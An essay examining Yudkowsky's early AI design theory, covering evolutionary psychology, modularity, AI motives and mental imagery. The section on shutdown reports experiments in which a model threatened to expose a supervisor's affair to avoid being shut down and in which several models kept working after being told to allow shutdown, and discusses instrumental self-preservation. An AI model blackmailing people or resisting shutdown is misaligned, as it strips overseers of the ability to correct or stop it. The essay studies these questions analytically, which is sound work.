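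Yudkowsky knew this. He warned against using evolution as a template and listed several things that a human designer can do and evolution can't. A designer can add several parts in one coordinated change, even if none would be useful alone, and can build a part now because a later plan will need it. Our ancestors had very complex minds long before they had general intelligence. He thought an AI could reverse this order, starting as a set of crude subsystems that already fitted together. He also saw the weakness in arguing from past failure. Researchers' failure to build intelligence without senses doesn't prove that senses are necessary, since they also failed to build it without legs.

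With these concessions, conclusions about machines can no longer be deduced from facts about humans. The argument is still useful as advice about what to leave out, and Yudkowsky's best example is face recognition. The psychologist Susan Carey had argued from cases of brain damage that the machinery people use to recognize faces also gives them their very fine visual expertise in general. Later brain imaging also suggests this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a region that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces is also active when people perceive cars and birds. A designer who left face recognition out of an early AI as a human social peculiarity might therefore lose a general skill with it. This is a reason to find out what a part does before discarding it, though it doesn't oblige anybody to copy the part.

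The argument from vision is better support for a complicated design because it does not depend on evolution. Any machine, evolved or designed, needs assumptions about the world to recover a solid scene from a flat image. But programmers need not write those assumptions in by hand if the machine can learn them, as later neural networks did.

### Physics envy

Yudkowsky used "physics envy" for the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence, as a few equations underlie many physical phenomena. Tooby and Cosmides had found the same habit in psychology, where researchers defended general-purpose mechanisms by arguing that it was unscientific to multiply mechanisms in the head. According to Yudkowsky, each AI project took up one feature of the mind, such as deduction or parallel processing, and ignored the others. When the project failed, the field discarded its idea as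 a false theory, though it might have been one useful component among many.

Yudkowsky supported this by observing which tools survived. Search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms and semantic nets can all run alone. A semantic net is simple enough to write on a sheet of paper, and a project that adds one doesn't have to build a memory system or mental imagery first. Tools that need a large surrounding system found few users. This is plausible, but physics envy isn't needed to explain it, since programmers in every field reuse what is easy to copy. Yudkowsky himself guessed that other projects neglected Eurisko's methods because its source code was not open and nobody could rebuild the design in an afternoon.

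The charge is too broad as history. HEARSAY II, one of his own five big wins, relied on cooperating modules, and the people who wrote expert systems did not think that a single rule, such as one about blood infections, was the essence of thought. Minsky also rejected the single principle, but he had complained of nearly the opposite fault, too many narrow specialists. The diagnosis best fits the minority of projects that promised general intelligence from one method.

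Yudkowsky also wrote that blank-slate ideas had seeped into AI from the Standard Social Science Model, but he did not trace how. Tooby and Cosmides give some reason to suspect influence in the other direction, from computing to social science. They describe the anthropologist Clifford Geertz as treating the mind as a general-purpose computer that gets its programs from culture.

Tooby and Cosmides cited artificial intelligence among the fields whose results show that a purely general-purpose mind could not do what people do. They pointed to the immense difficulty programmers had in reproducing sight, and to the failure to build machines that approached human speech. If AI's difficulties are part of the evidence that the mind has many specialized mechanisms, those mechanisms aren't independent evidence for why AI had difficulties, and treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice.

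### Is the mind modular throughout?

Many evolutionary psychologists later defended "massive modularity", the thesis that the mind consists of specialized modules throughout, including the parts that reason and plan. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book made modules a central topic, rejected it. For him the main feature of a module is that it uses only its own information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the process that judges length does not use the viewer's knowledge.

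Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but that reasoning could not, because any fact may bear on any belief, and people also judge a belief by how well it fits everything else they accept. A sealed module has no access to all those facts and beliefs. His objection has little force against a supersystem whose parts exchange information freely. But Fodor also held that such wide-ranging thought does not divide into parts that a scientist can isolate and study, which is a problem for a designer who wants to test parts in isolation.

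He also argued that a mind made up only of specialists would need a dispatcher to send each perception to the right one, and that this dispatcher would have to handle perceptions of every kind. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett replied that no dispatcher is necessary. Perceptual systems could put their results in a shared workspace, where each specialist would respond only to what matched it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. HEARSAY II's blackboard worked in much this way, which shows that the idea is practical, but that system still had one general part, its scheduler.

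The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the leading positive argument for specialized mental mechanisms to Cosmides and Tooby. They argued that our ancestors had to solve recurring problems such as finding food and mates, and that selection favoured specialists because they solve such problems faster and more reliably than generalists. The philosopher Richard Samuels doubted that specialists have this advantage, since a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialized programs might do as well. His alternative matters to AI designers because they could build the general mechanisms and let the library grow with experience.

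Another philosopher, David Buller, argued that the brain's plasticity is evidence against an innate layout of modules, since experience greatly alters the brain as it develops. Defenders of massive modularity have answered that modules need not be innate, and that in any case specific genes are linked to the normal development of parts of the cortex.

In a 1979 paper, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every feature as an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches beneath a dome. The mosaics fill these spaces so well that the spaces seem to exist for them, but any dome on arches produces such spaces. In 1990 Lewontin suggested that human cognition might itself be a by-product of a brain that grew large for other reasons. Tooby and Cosmides replied that accidents don't assemble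 intricate working systems, and that even their opponents accept the eye, which is an information-processing device, as an adaptation. This reply works for sight but is weaker for reasoning, since Tooby and Cosmides themselves acknowledged that it was then hard to say how well engineered the rest of the mind is.

Yudkowsky answered that the spandrels, whatever their origin, "are still holding the roof up". This is the right reply for his purposes, because a builder needs to know what a feature does now, and a by-product can be essential. But a designer might also get a by-product of brain size by enlarging a simple system, which is not what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

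The evidence for particular high-level modules is thin. Some researchers claimed that brain damage could destroy the ability to reason about social exchange, including Cosmides's cheater detection, and leave other abilities intact, but critics found that the patients had other social impairments. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which suggests a general mechanism, although specialized mechanisms that share parts would produce the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised July 2025) finds no compelling general argument for massive modularity and recommends scepticism, but doesn't rule out modules in higher thought.

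Some of the disagreement may come from the word "module". Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, called the debate "ill-posed and confused". Drawing partly on Marr, they argued that the two sides work at different levels of analysis. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" to mean a mechanism with a specialized function, while their critics use it to mean a mechanism cut off from the rest of what a person knows. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, disagreed, arguing that most defenders also claim that a module deals with only one kind of content, so a real dispute remains. Barrett has given up Fodor's sealed modules. In Cognition and Culture's *'The Shape of Thought' Book Club*, he described Fodor's version as perhaps beautiful, but about as likely to be true as the mind is to resemble "a cube of quartz". Yudkowsky's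 supersystem needs only the weaker sense, specialized function, which is the easiest to defend but gives a designer the least guidance about where one part ends and the next begins.

Other critics question the method. The philosopher Subrena Smith argued that evolutionary psychologists can't show that a present mental mechanism descends from an ancestral one that did the same job, according to *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Steven Pinker replied on the same blog, in *pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), that her argument would also refute evolutionary explanations that hardly anyone doubts, such as those of sexual desire and parents' protectiveness. Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?* that a psychology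 of adaptations and computations is incompatible with taking development seriously.

The newest exchange is about whether the claims are testable. In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) defended the field against the old charge that no evidence could refute it. According to their reply to commentators, *Beyond falsifiability* (2026), Geary and Moore both accepted that the hypotheses are falsifiable. The reply also addresses Moore's remaining objection, that evolutionary explanations add nothing to developmental ones. Agreement about testing does little to settle how many specialized mechanisms a mind contains. If a proposed mechanism for jealousy fails its test, that counts only against that mechanism, and proposals about language or cheating still have to be tested separately.

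## Evolutionary psychology and the motives of an artificial mind

Evolutionary psychology also gave Yudkowsky a way to predict what an AI would want. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he called anthropomorphic thinking, the habit of reading human traits into other minds, "the curse of futurists". He thought people who expected an AI to resent its makers or put itself first were describing humans. He believed a "Friendly AI", his name for a machine that acts to benefit people and doesn't harm them, was possible partly because it would not start out with human instincts.

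### The argument in five steps

1. Selfishness, resentment, the wish for status, the urge to retaliate and a flattering view of oneself are complex functional adaptations. Natural selection assembled them because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Complex adaptations are nearly universal within a species, so almost every human has these traits.
3. Humans are the only intelligent beings that people have ever dealt with, so people mistake the traits for features of any mind.
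4. Complex machinery does not appear without a cause. It has to evolve, or somebody has to design it.
5. An AI that programmers design will therefore lack these traits unless somebody builds them in.

Yudkowsky illustrated step 4 with a pizza, which doesn't start growing on palm trees. He returned to step 3 in a journal article (Yudkowsky, 2006), where he wrote that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. People take anything so universal for granted, he argued, and never ask whether it will be there. His example was a supposed artificial intelligence in the film *The Matrix*. By then he no longer recommended the 2001 document as an introduction, and asked people to link instead to a newer chapter on AI and global risk.

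The genetic argument behind step 2 is sound for complex adaptations, but step 1 assumes that all the listed traits are adaptations of this kind. A trait can also be universal because everybody learns it. Anyone who lives in a group that gives its leaders more food and more say has a reason to seek high rank, with or without an instinct for it. If people's status seeking is partly learned from these benefits, an AI in the same position could learn it too.

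Yudkowsky made this distinction when he discussed friendship. He wrote that any intelligent agent among rough equals has a reason to cooperate with those who can help or hurt it, even if its only goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. Human friends also stay loyal when loyalty doesn't benefit them, and he thought an AI would do that only if its programmers arranged for it.

Step 3 describes a real error. People have credited the sun, the winds and rocks with goals. But an error in someone's reasoning does not show that the conclusion is false. "Humans resist being killed, so an AI will resist being switched off" is a bad argument, but an AI might still resist for some other reason.

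### A punch in the nose

Yudkowsky's longest example is retaliation. A person who is hit in the nose feels a surge of adrenaline and makes fists without deciding to. Yudkowsky imagined a young AI that notes that a fist has struck its nose and decides to stand somewhere else next time. A slightly more experienced AI might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should sometimes punch itself.

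Before such an AI could invent hitting back, it would have to work out several things that humans don't need to learn: that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was opposing it as an opponent does in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. In another example, somebody who hates technology removes a gigabyte of memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI would notice that it now had less memory than it needed to predict congestion. But it could not easily realize that the attacker hated it personally, because it might not divide the world into "me" and everything else.

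People told Yudkowsky that if an AI learned that retaliation is sometimes useful, it would give itself an instinct to retaliate, because instinct is faster than reasoning. He answered that humans have the instinct because it evolved long before general intelligence, and because neurons are too slow for people to reason during a fight. A processor that takes two billion steps a second can work through the reasons again each time. He guessed that an instinct would make the AI's response between 0.01 and 1 percent faster. But the AI would then sometimes retaliate when doing so defeated its own purposes, so by its present goals the gain in speed would not justify the change.

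This reply depends on Yudkowsky's design, in which an AI has one top-level goal and values everything else only as long as it predicts that the thing will serve that goal. Neural networks that learn by reward don't separate goals from predictions in this way, and a habit can outlast its usefulness. Yudkowsky did consider habit. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks, then asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen". He thought that an AI able to foresee such faults would want to prevent them. His argument is reasonable for a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself, but it does not apply to a system that can't detect its own habits.

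### Selfishness and self-flattery

Yudkowsky considered the lack of a self-centred goal system perhaps the deepest difference between a Friendly AI and a human. As an illustration, he imagined a person pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to ask "Where?" Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved goals centre on the individual who has them. He insisted that self-concern has to be added to a mind, and that an AI without it is not suppressing anything.

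He rejected the idea that any intelligent being must pursue its own pleasure on the same grounds. Pain warns an animal of damage and teaches it to avoid what hurt it, but reasoning can do both. An AI that slips on a banana peel can work out which habit of attention made it miss the peel, and it can keep its weight off a broken toe because further damage would hinder its work. If it foresaw a future in which it did nothing but enjoy itself, it would judge that future by its present goals and see it as a malfunction.

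Humans also hold beliefs that favour themselves, and he explained these with a story set 20,000 years ago. Four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the privileges of the job, and nobody supports him. The second wants to serve the tribe but can honestly promise only to do as well as anybody else. The third wants the privileges and lies about her abilities, but her listeners have evolved to detect lies. The fourth wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others, so he can make the best promises without lying. Selection therefore favours people who overrate themselves.

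The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed in the 1970s that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Yudkowsky's story makes the idea clear but is not evidence for it. The story also leaves out the listeners, who would gain by discounting even sincere boasts after several boastful chiefs had led their tribe into trouble.

Yudkowsky listed three conditions needed to produce the bias: competition and cooperation with others, situations where one can either lie or tell the truth, and outward signs of belief that are hard to fake. Without them, he argued, an AI was as likely to bend its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour. He made an exception for malfunctions, which are more likely to involve something inside the AI than a tadpole. For example, an AI might come to value its own indicator of success, which resembles what one of Eurisko's rules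 did. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which meets some of these conditions. An answer that sounds confident may score well even when it is wrong. But raters can't see whether the model believes its answer, so the training does little to favour sincere error over bluffing.

### Rebellion and the wrong worries

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI would rebel, calling it an absurdity in the heading of the passage. Our ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where politics decided who got food and mates. They evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status and overthrow the chief when they saw a chance. An AI has no such history. Even an AI that tried to exterminate humanity, he argued, would not give a speech saying that humans, like the dinosaurs, had had their time.

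He still thought AI could be dangerous. He wrote that an AI traffic controller whose only goal was to reduce congestion might start running over pedestrians because it had never considered that this was bad. Films had taught people to fear AI as a resentful slave and to keep adding restraints. He wanted programmers to focus on giving the AI the right goals, since an AI that could rewrite itself would escape any restraint it disliked.

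That advice goes further than the argument about instincts supports, because restraints can also limit the damage from an AI that bears no grudge but is mistaken about its goals. Yudkowsky accepted some restraints, such as protection against programming errors or memory faults, because he thought a Friendly AI would agree they were sensible.

### What the AI was to take from human nature

Yudkowsky also used evolutionary psychology to decide what to put into the AI. He wanted the AI to treat the programmers' statements as evidence about what is right, rather than copy any programmer's moral opinions. It would then learn what had caused those opinions. He called these causes "shapers", which range from explicit principles, such as the equality of persons, to habits of thought that all humans share.

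His example is a proposal that an AI should give half the usual weight to the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p". Most listeners reject it at once because nobody has offered a reason. If its supporter says that such people give 90 percent of all mime performances, the claim is silly but has the right form, since it points to something special about them. He took the demand for such a reason to be a human universal, and explained it by the need to persuade others. "Look out for John Doe" is a poor argument to anybody but John Doe, so people who want support have to appeal to principles that their listeners share.

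On this account, humans evolved both fair-minded principles and a talent for rationalization, which lets them profess the principles without always acting on them. An AI could learn the principles without the rationalization. Yudkowsky expected AIs taught by two different people to agree on morality much more closely than their teachers did. For cases where the programmers felt sure that something was wrong but could not fully explain why, he proposed "anchors", marks that would prompt the AI to look for the missing reasons.

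Choosing which human motives to keep is difficult because revenge and loyalty to one's own group are as universal as fairness. Yudkowsky's AI would judge each shaper by the rest of its morality, starting from beliefs its programmers supply, that altruism is good and rationalization is bad. These may be good beliefs, and he argued that most people share them, but what humans have in common does not by itself determine that the AI should start from them.

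### Reasons to stay switched on

The best-known objection to the reassuring side of the argument doesn't depend on an AI having human instincts. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in 2012, arguing that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

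Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2001, under the name "convergent subgoals". An AI that wants a certain kind of future will usually want that future to contain a capable agent with the same goals, and the simplest way to ensure this is to survive. It values its survival only as a means, so another agent with identical goals would do just as well. He also warned that an AI whose goals can always be served slightly better by more computing power has a reason to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. It would refrain only if its goals gave some weight to the present arrangement of matter.

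He also gave the limits of the rule. An AI whose goal can be achieved once and for all has no reason to survive afterwards, and an AI whose goal is to shut itself down won't try to survive. Even a subgoal that serves most goals doesn't override any particular goal. An AI that wanted to survive only to help people would not harm people to survive. So he denied that convergent subgoals were a "killer problem", but he gave them as the main reason the first superintelligent AI had to be Friendly.

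The objection therefore does not refute steps 1 to 4, or even step 5 if read literally, because an AI may lack the instinct for self-preservation and still act to preserve itself. It does refute the comforting inference that a machine without our instincts won't do the things those instincts make us do. Yudkowsky did not draw that inference about survival or resources, but a reader who stopped at the pages on rebellion might.

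Some philosophers think the objection claims too much. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that survival may serve one while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. So although survival helps with most goals taken singly, it does not follow that an agent with a mixture of goals will pursue it. The inference is weaker still where the agent's survival would mean a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also wreck many of the things it might want. Yudkowsky put a similar limit on the rule, but he was less willing to assume that the mixture would include human welfare unless somebody had worked hard to put it there.

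In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the worry mathematically. An agent faces a button that will shut it down, and someone may press it. The agent can leave the button alone, interfere to make a press less likely, or try to press it, which makes a press more likely. Under six assumptions about rational choice, the agent will reliably interfere if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with it pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the results. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He also describes his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop.

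### Motives learned from human writing

Step 5 lists only two ways for an AI to get a human motive, evolution and deliberate design. Language models have shown that an AI can also get one without a programmer building it in, by learning to continue human text, since humans write a great deal about revenge, ambition and the fear of death. Step 4 still holds, because the complexity still has a cause in the evolved minds of the people who wrote the text.

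Yudkowsky came near this possibility in a footnote, where he granted that a fairly stupid AI might find the answer "punch back" in its memories of human literature. It might equally try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain that the attacker no longer loved it. He took this as a sign of poor understanding that a more intelligent AI would outgrow. Similarly, in his notes on films, he thought the uncut version of *Terminator 2* better explained than the released one, because the machine acquires human behaviour only after a boy has switched on its ability to learn and told it to do so.

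The possibility is also a problem for his plan to teach the AI morality from human explanations, because the same writing contains both principles and rationalizations. A system that learns to predict all of it learns both.

In the best-known test of a model's behaviour under threat, from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This is strong evidence against any claim that a machine that did not evolve won't blackmail people to stay running, but it is poor evidence about why the model made the threat, which it could have written either by reasoning from its goals or by continuing a familiar kind of story.

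Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2026. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of mathematics problems and to call a command for each new problem. Partway through, the models were told that the next call would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

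Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. When the researchers added that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. Thorstad questions how much their study shows. He notes that the models had orders to finish a task, that the study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance after the added instructions came from one model. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models that the way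 to comply was to keep calling the command for the next task. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

That last result counts against a human-like fear of death, since a model that had one should have resisted more. It also fits badly with a single-minded pursuit of the task, because a clearer order would not change what a model needs to finish. The models behaved more like Thorstad's dog, with Grok 4 slower to let go. So the experiment does little to undermine step 5 as a claim about instincts. It supports only a mild form of the instrumental objection, in which models sometimes keep working on a task after an unclear order to stop.

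Yudkowsky had predicted something like this for AIs built by evolution. People told him that AIs would have to evolve and would therefore become selfish. He replied that if programmers bred AIs by their scores on mental tests, the AIs' final goal would probably be to solve the problem in front of them, not to serve themselves. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models on tasks such as mathematics, differs from evolution but also rewards whatever solves the problem.

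*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a newer test that avoids some of the weaknesses Thorstad lists. It inserts one of six shutdown requests at a chosen point in a recorded conversation from any task. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask to check the operator's signature. Since the instructions identify the trusted operator and define these choices, a refusal would be harder to blame on confusion about how to comply. But a refusal would not show whether the agent was protecting its task or acting out a part it had learned from stories about machines. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without such stories.

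## Mental imagery and sensory modalities for an AI

Yudkowsky left human instincts out of his AI design but kept mental imagery, the ability to picture something that isn't there. In his 2002 theory, a thought is a structure of concepts that builds or changes a mental image, so a machine without imagery couldn't think. Psychologists had argued since the early 1970s about whether mental images work like pictures, and he built on one side of that argument.

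### Turning figures in the mind

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler gave eight people 1,600 pairs of drawings to compare. Each drawing showed a solid figure of ten cubes, joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same figure from different angles, and the other half showed a figure and its mirror image, which could not be rotated to match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

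People took about one second to answer "same" when both drawings showed a figure at the same angle, and roughly another second for each 60 degrees between the views, so a half turn took a little over four seconds. Figures turned in depth, as a door turns, took no longer than figures turned flat on the page, like the hands of a clock. The participants said they had imagined one figure turning until it lined up with the other, and a steady turn at about 60 degrees a second would produce these times.

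Stephen Kosslyn found a similar pattern for distance. In a 1978 experiment with Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser, people memorized a map of an invented island with seven landmarks, including a hut and a lake. They pictured the map and concentrated on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it and pressed a button when it arrived. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart. Kosslyn concluded that images are depictive, meaning that each part of the image stands for a part of the object and distances in the image correspond to distances on the object. A description such as "the hut is south of the lake" is not laid out this way.

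### Pictures or descriptions

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought these experiments measured what people know about seeing. People know that a speck takes longer to travel farther across a map, and may unintentionally reproduce the delay when they imagine it. In a 1981 paper he reported that the effect of distance disappeared when people pictured a map but did a task that involved no movement, such as giving the compass direction from one place to another. He held that the mind stores abstract descriptions. People may feel that they are looking at a picture, but this doesn't show how the brain stores the information.

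Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn answered part of this in 1985. They led the experimenters to expect a different pattern of times, but times still increased with distance. Hints from the experimenters therefore probably did not produce the result. This does not answer Pylyshyn's main point, because the participants still knew that longer journeys take more time.

Reaction times could probably never have settled whether people store mental images as pictures. The psychologist John Anderson pointed out in 1978 that a theory of imagery needs both a form of storage and a process that works on it, and that a change in one can make up for a change in the other. A program could store Shepard and Metzler's figures as lists of coordinates and turn them one degree at a time. Its running time would increase in a straight line with the angle of rotation, as people's reaction times did, even though it stored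 no pictures.

Kosslyn therefore looked for evidence in the brain. The primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, forms a rough map of the retina, with the centre of gaze at the back of the head and the edges farther forward. In 1995 he and his colleagues scanned twelve people who were imagining objects with their eyes closed. Large imagined objects produced activity farther forward than small ones, as large visible objects do. In 1999 his group briefly disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, which made people slower at comparing sets of stripes, whether they saw the stripes or imagined them.

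Evidence from brain damage is mixed. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti described two patients in Milan who ignored things on their left. When they imagined standing in the city's main square and facing the cathedral, they named mostly buildings on the right. When they imagined standing on the cathedral steps and facing the other way, they named the buildings they had left out. Their images evidently had a left and a right side. But some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid images, which is evidence against the idea that images depend on the map there.

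Yudkowsky also cited a 1977 study by Ronald Finke and Marty Schmidt. People who look for several minutes at black stripes on coloured backgrounds, such as vertical stripes on red and horizontal ones on green, then see a faint tint of the opposite colour on black-and-white stripes. Finke and Schmidt reported a similar but weaker effect when people looked at plain coloured fields and imagined the stripes, though other psychologists later disputed that imagery had caused it.

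Yudkowsky sided with Kosslyn and wrote that theorists like Pylyshyn "defy introspection". This is a poor objection, since Pylyshyn never denied that people seem to see pictures. Yudkowsky's appeal to the brain evidence was better. In 2015 Joel Pearson and Kosslyn declared the debate over, arguing that such evidence showed that at least some images are depictive. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues pooled 46 brain-imaging studies and found that imagery reliably involves part of the left fusiform gyrus, a later stage of vision that helps in recognizing objects, but found no evidence that it involves the early visual areas. Researchers now mostly agree that imagery uses parts of the visual system, but still disagree about how far down that system it reaches and whether a map-like layout plays any role in it.

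Yudkowsky's design requires the same feature detectors to work on both seen and imagined things. The later stages of vision could do this on their own, so an AI designer can leave open whether the earliest stages take part in imagery.

### From domdules to modalities

In the designs of 1998 to 2000, the domdule did this work. Yudkowsky gave a one-minute definition of it in *The Plan to Singularity*, with four functions that he abbreviated as RNUI.

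| Function | What the domdule has to do | An illustration from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | Hold data structures that mirror the basic elements of the domain | The squares and the pieces on them |
| Notice | Mark simple facts about those structures, such as relations, similarities and small predictions | This bishop attacks that knight |
| Understand | Connect the simple facts with goals, causes and larger designs | The knight guards the king, so the attack matters |
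| Invent | Start from a goal and create a design that achieves it | Find a move that wins the knight |

Small programs called codelets were to do the noticing, each looking for one kind of fact and attaching a note to the data. The converse of noticing was simple manipulation, by which the AI could change its representations directly.

In September 1999 Matt Gingell, a reader of the Extropians list, told Yudkowsky that this design looked like classical AI, with modules full of knowledge about particular subjects and a central model of the world to connect them. Yudkowsky replied that domdules held codelets and no knowledge, and that their domains were things like causality and similarity rather than the French Revolution or cars. He added that the design had no central world-model, because "world-model" was only a name for the linked contents of all the domdules.

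The reply is fair to the general domdules, but Yudkowsky also planned domdules for particular applications, such as analyzing a company's cash flow. A programmer would write the domdule, and the AI would apply its general skills to it. For example, an AI that knew how to look for anomalies could, after a little experience, find them in cash flow. For the first version, he expected programmers to write the noticing functions by hand and attach standard labels to them. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if two domdules could work together only when the designer of one knew about the other. These plans are much closer to what Gingell had described.

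By May 2000 the module had a smaller role. Yudkowsky insisted that a "codic cortex", a modality for program code, perceives code but doesn't write it. It notices low-level features and builds higher-level ones from them, and it can also turn an imagined high-level feature into low-level detail. Another part of the mind later judges what a feature is good for. The modality still represented and noticed features, but it no longer handled understanding and invention, which the 2002 theory assigns to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This made the module easier to define, since a programmer could build it without first explaining purpose or creativity, but it left the harder half of the old definition to the upper layers.

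### Running the senses in reverse

A feature detector works upward, from brightness to edges to shapes, as in Marr's theory of vision. In the 2002 chapter Yudkowsky added feature controllers, which work downward. A controller takes a high-level feature, such as "pyramid", and sets the lower-level features that would produce it. He expected a single mechanism to do both, so that whatever detects an edge could also draw one. The AI could then use one learned concept both to recognize a thing and to help imagine it.

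His evidence was mostly anatomical. In the cat, about a million nerve fibres run from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station behind the eyes, to the visual cortex, and about ten million run back. Neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for these returning fibres. He acknowledged that feature controllers were compatible with their theories but not part of them, whereas his own theory required them. He suggested that the controllers might have evolved first as downward signals that helped perception, for example by favouring one reading of an unclear shape, and served imagination only later.

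Exact reversal isn't possible, because detectors discard information. A detector that responds to a rise in brightness of ten units gives the same output for 10 to 20 as for 110 to 120. To draw the edge, a controller must get a starting brightness from the rest of the image or from a default. Machines can learn to do this kind of approximate reversal. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a neural network with one set of connections for recognizing patterns and another for generating them, and each set helped to train the other. That supports the general idea of a two-way system, but the network worked with small images and had no concepts to combine.

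### The triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky used the phrase "triangular light bulb" to show what feature controllers would be for. He chose it because it is harder than "green light bulb", where the colour just covers the object, or "triangular parking lot", where both things are flat. The roles also matter, since "triangular" changes the bulb and not the other way round. He separated what he noticed in his own mind from his guesses about what produced it.

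| Stage | What he noticed | What he guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a property | Nothing | Past use had already marked shape, and not colour or line width, as the thing "triangular" contributes |
| Fitting the shape | A flash of conflict between a flat triangle and a solid bulb | The mind tried several ideas related to "triangle" at once and kept the best fit, a pyramid |
| Checking the image | Glass edges that looked dangerously sharp | The perception that reacts to real sharp glass also reacted to the image |
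| Repairing the image | Smooth edges | Some process found or created a "knob", Hofstadter's word for an adjustable property, that ran from sharp to rounded |

The exercise was only an illustration, and other people might see a tetrahedron or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. The right-hand column is therefore a set of hypotheses, and he said he couldn't rule out a more creative process or a single route from triangle to pyramid.

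He called the whole process holonic conflict resolution. "Holonic" comes from the writer Arthur Koestler and describes something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole, such as a word in a sentence. A concept acts first on high-level feature controllers, which pass instructions down to lower ones. Each layer checks for conflicts and either resolves them or passes them back up, and the process stops when the image is good enough. The mind can thus detect the conflict between a flat triangle and a solid bulb before it works on the texture of the glass.

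Yudkowsky contrasted this with methods that repeatedly adjust a whole system to find the best overall solution. In a Hopfield network, for instance, linked units switch on and off until no single switch would improve the fit between them. He thought neurons were too slow for many repetitions and preferred one fairly smooth flow from top to bottom. His own example doesn't fully fit this, because he noticed the sharp edges only once the image was complete, and the repair had to start again from there. The theory also lacks an account of how a layer recognizes a conflict or what counts as good enough. He accurately described it as a framework in which someone could propose specific methods, so the light bulb example doesn't test it.

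While editing the chapter, Yudkowsky came across the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 paper *Perceptual Symbol Systems*, which already argued that concepts are stored fragments of perception that people combine to simulate things. He gave Barsalou full credit for publishing the idea first. By this account, Yudkowsky did not take his theory from Barsalou, though some of the evidence Barsalou had collected supports both theories.

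### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky proposed starting an AI in small virtual worlds, each with a matching sensory modality, rather than with human sight. Scientists understood vision better than any other part of the brain, but not well enough to build it, and it uses enormous computing power. His 2002 list of worlds, in order of difficulty, was billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a Go board with 100 points on a side, and some form of program code.

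A virtual world makes the first stage of perception easy. Human eyes receive only light, and the brain has to work out which objects it came from. In a simulated billiard game, the AI's senses can read the positions of the balls directly from the data that define the world. Programmers could blur the data and then build a modality to undo the blur, but Yudkowsky thought the two efforts would mostly cancel out. He still called the shortcut dangerous, because it removes a source of complexity that shaped every natural mind. It also limits what the early AI could understand, since a mind that knew only Go and program code would have nothing to build an image of a light bulb from.

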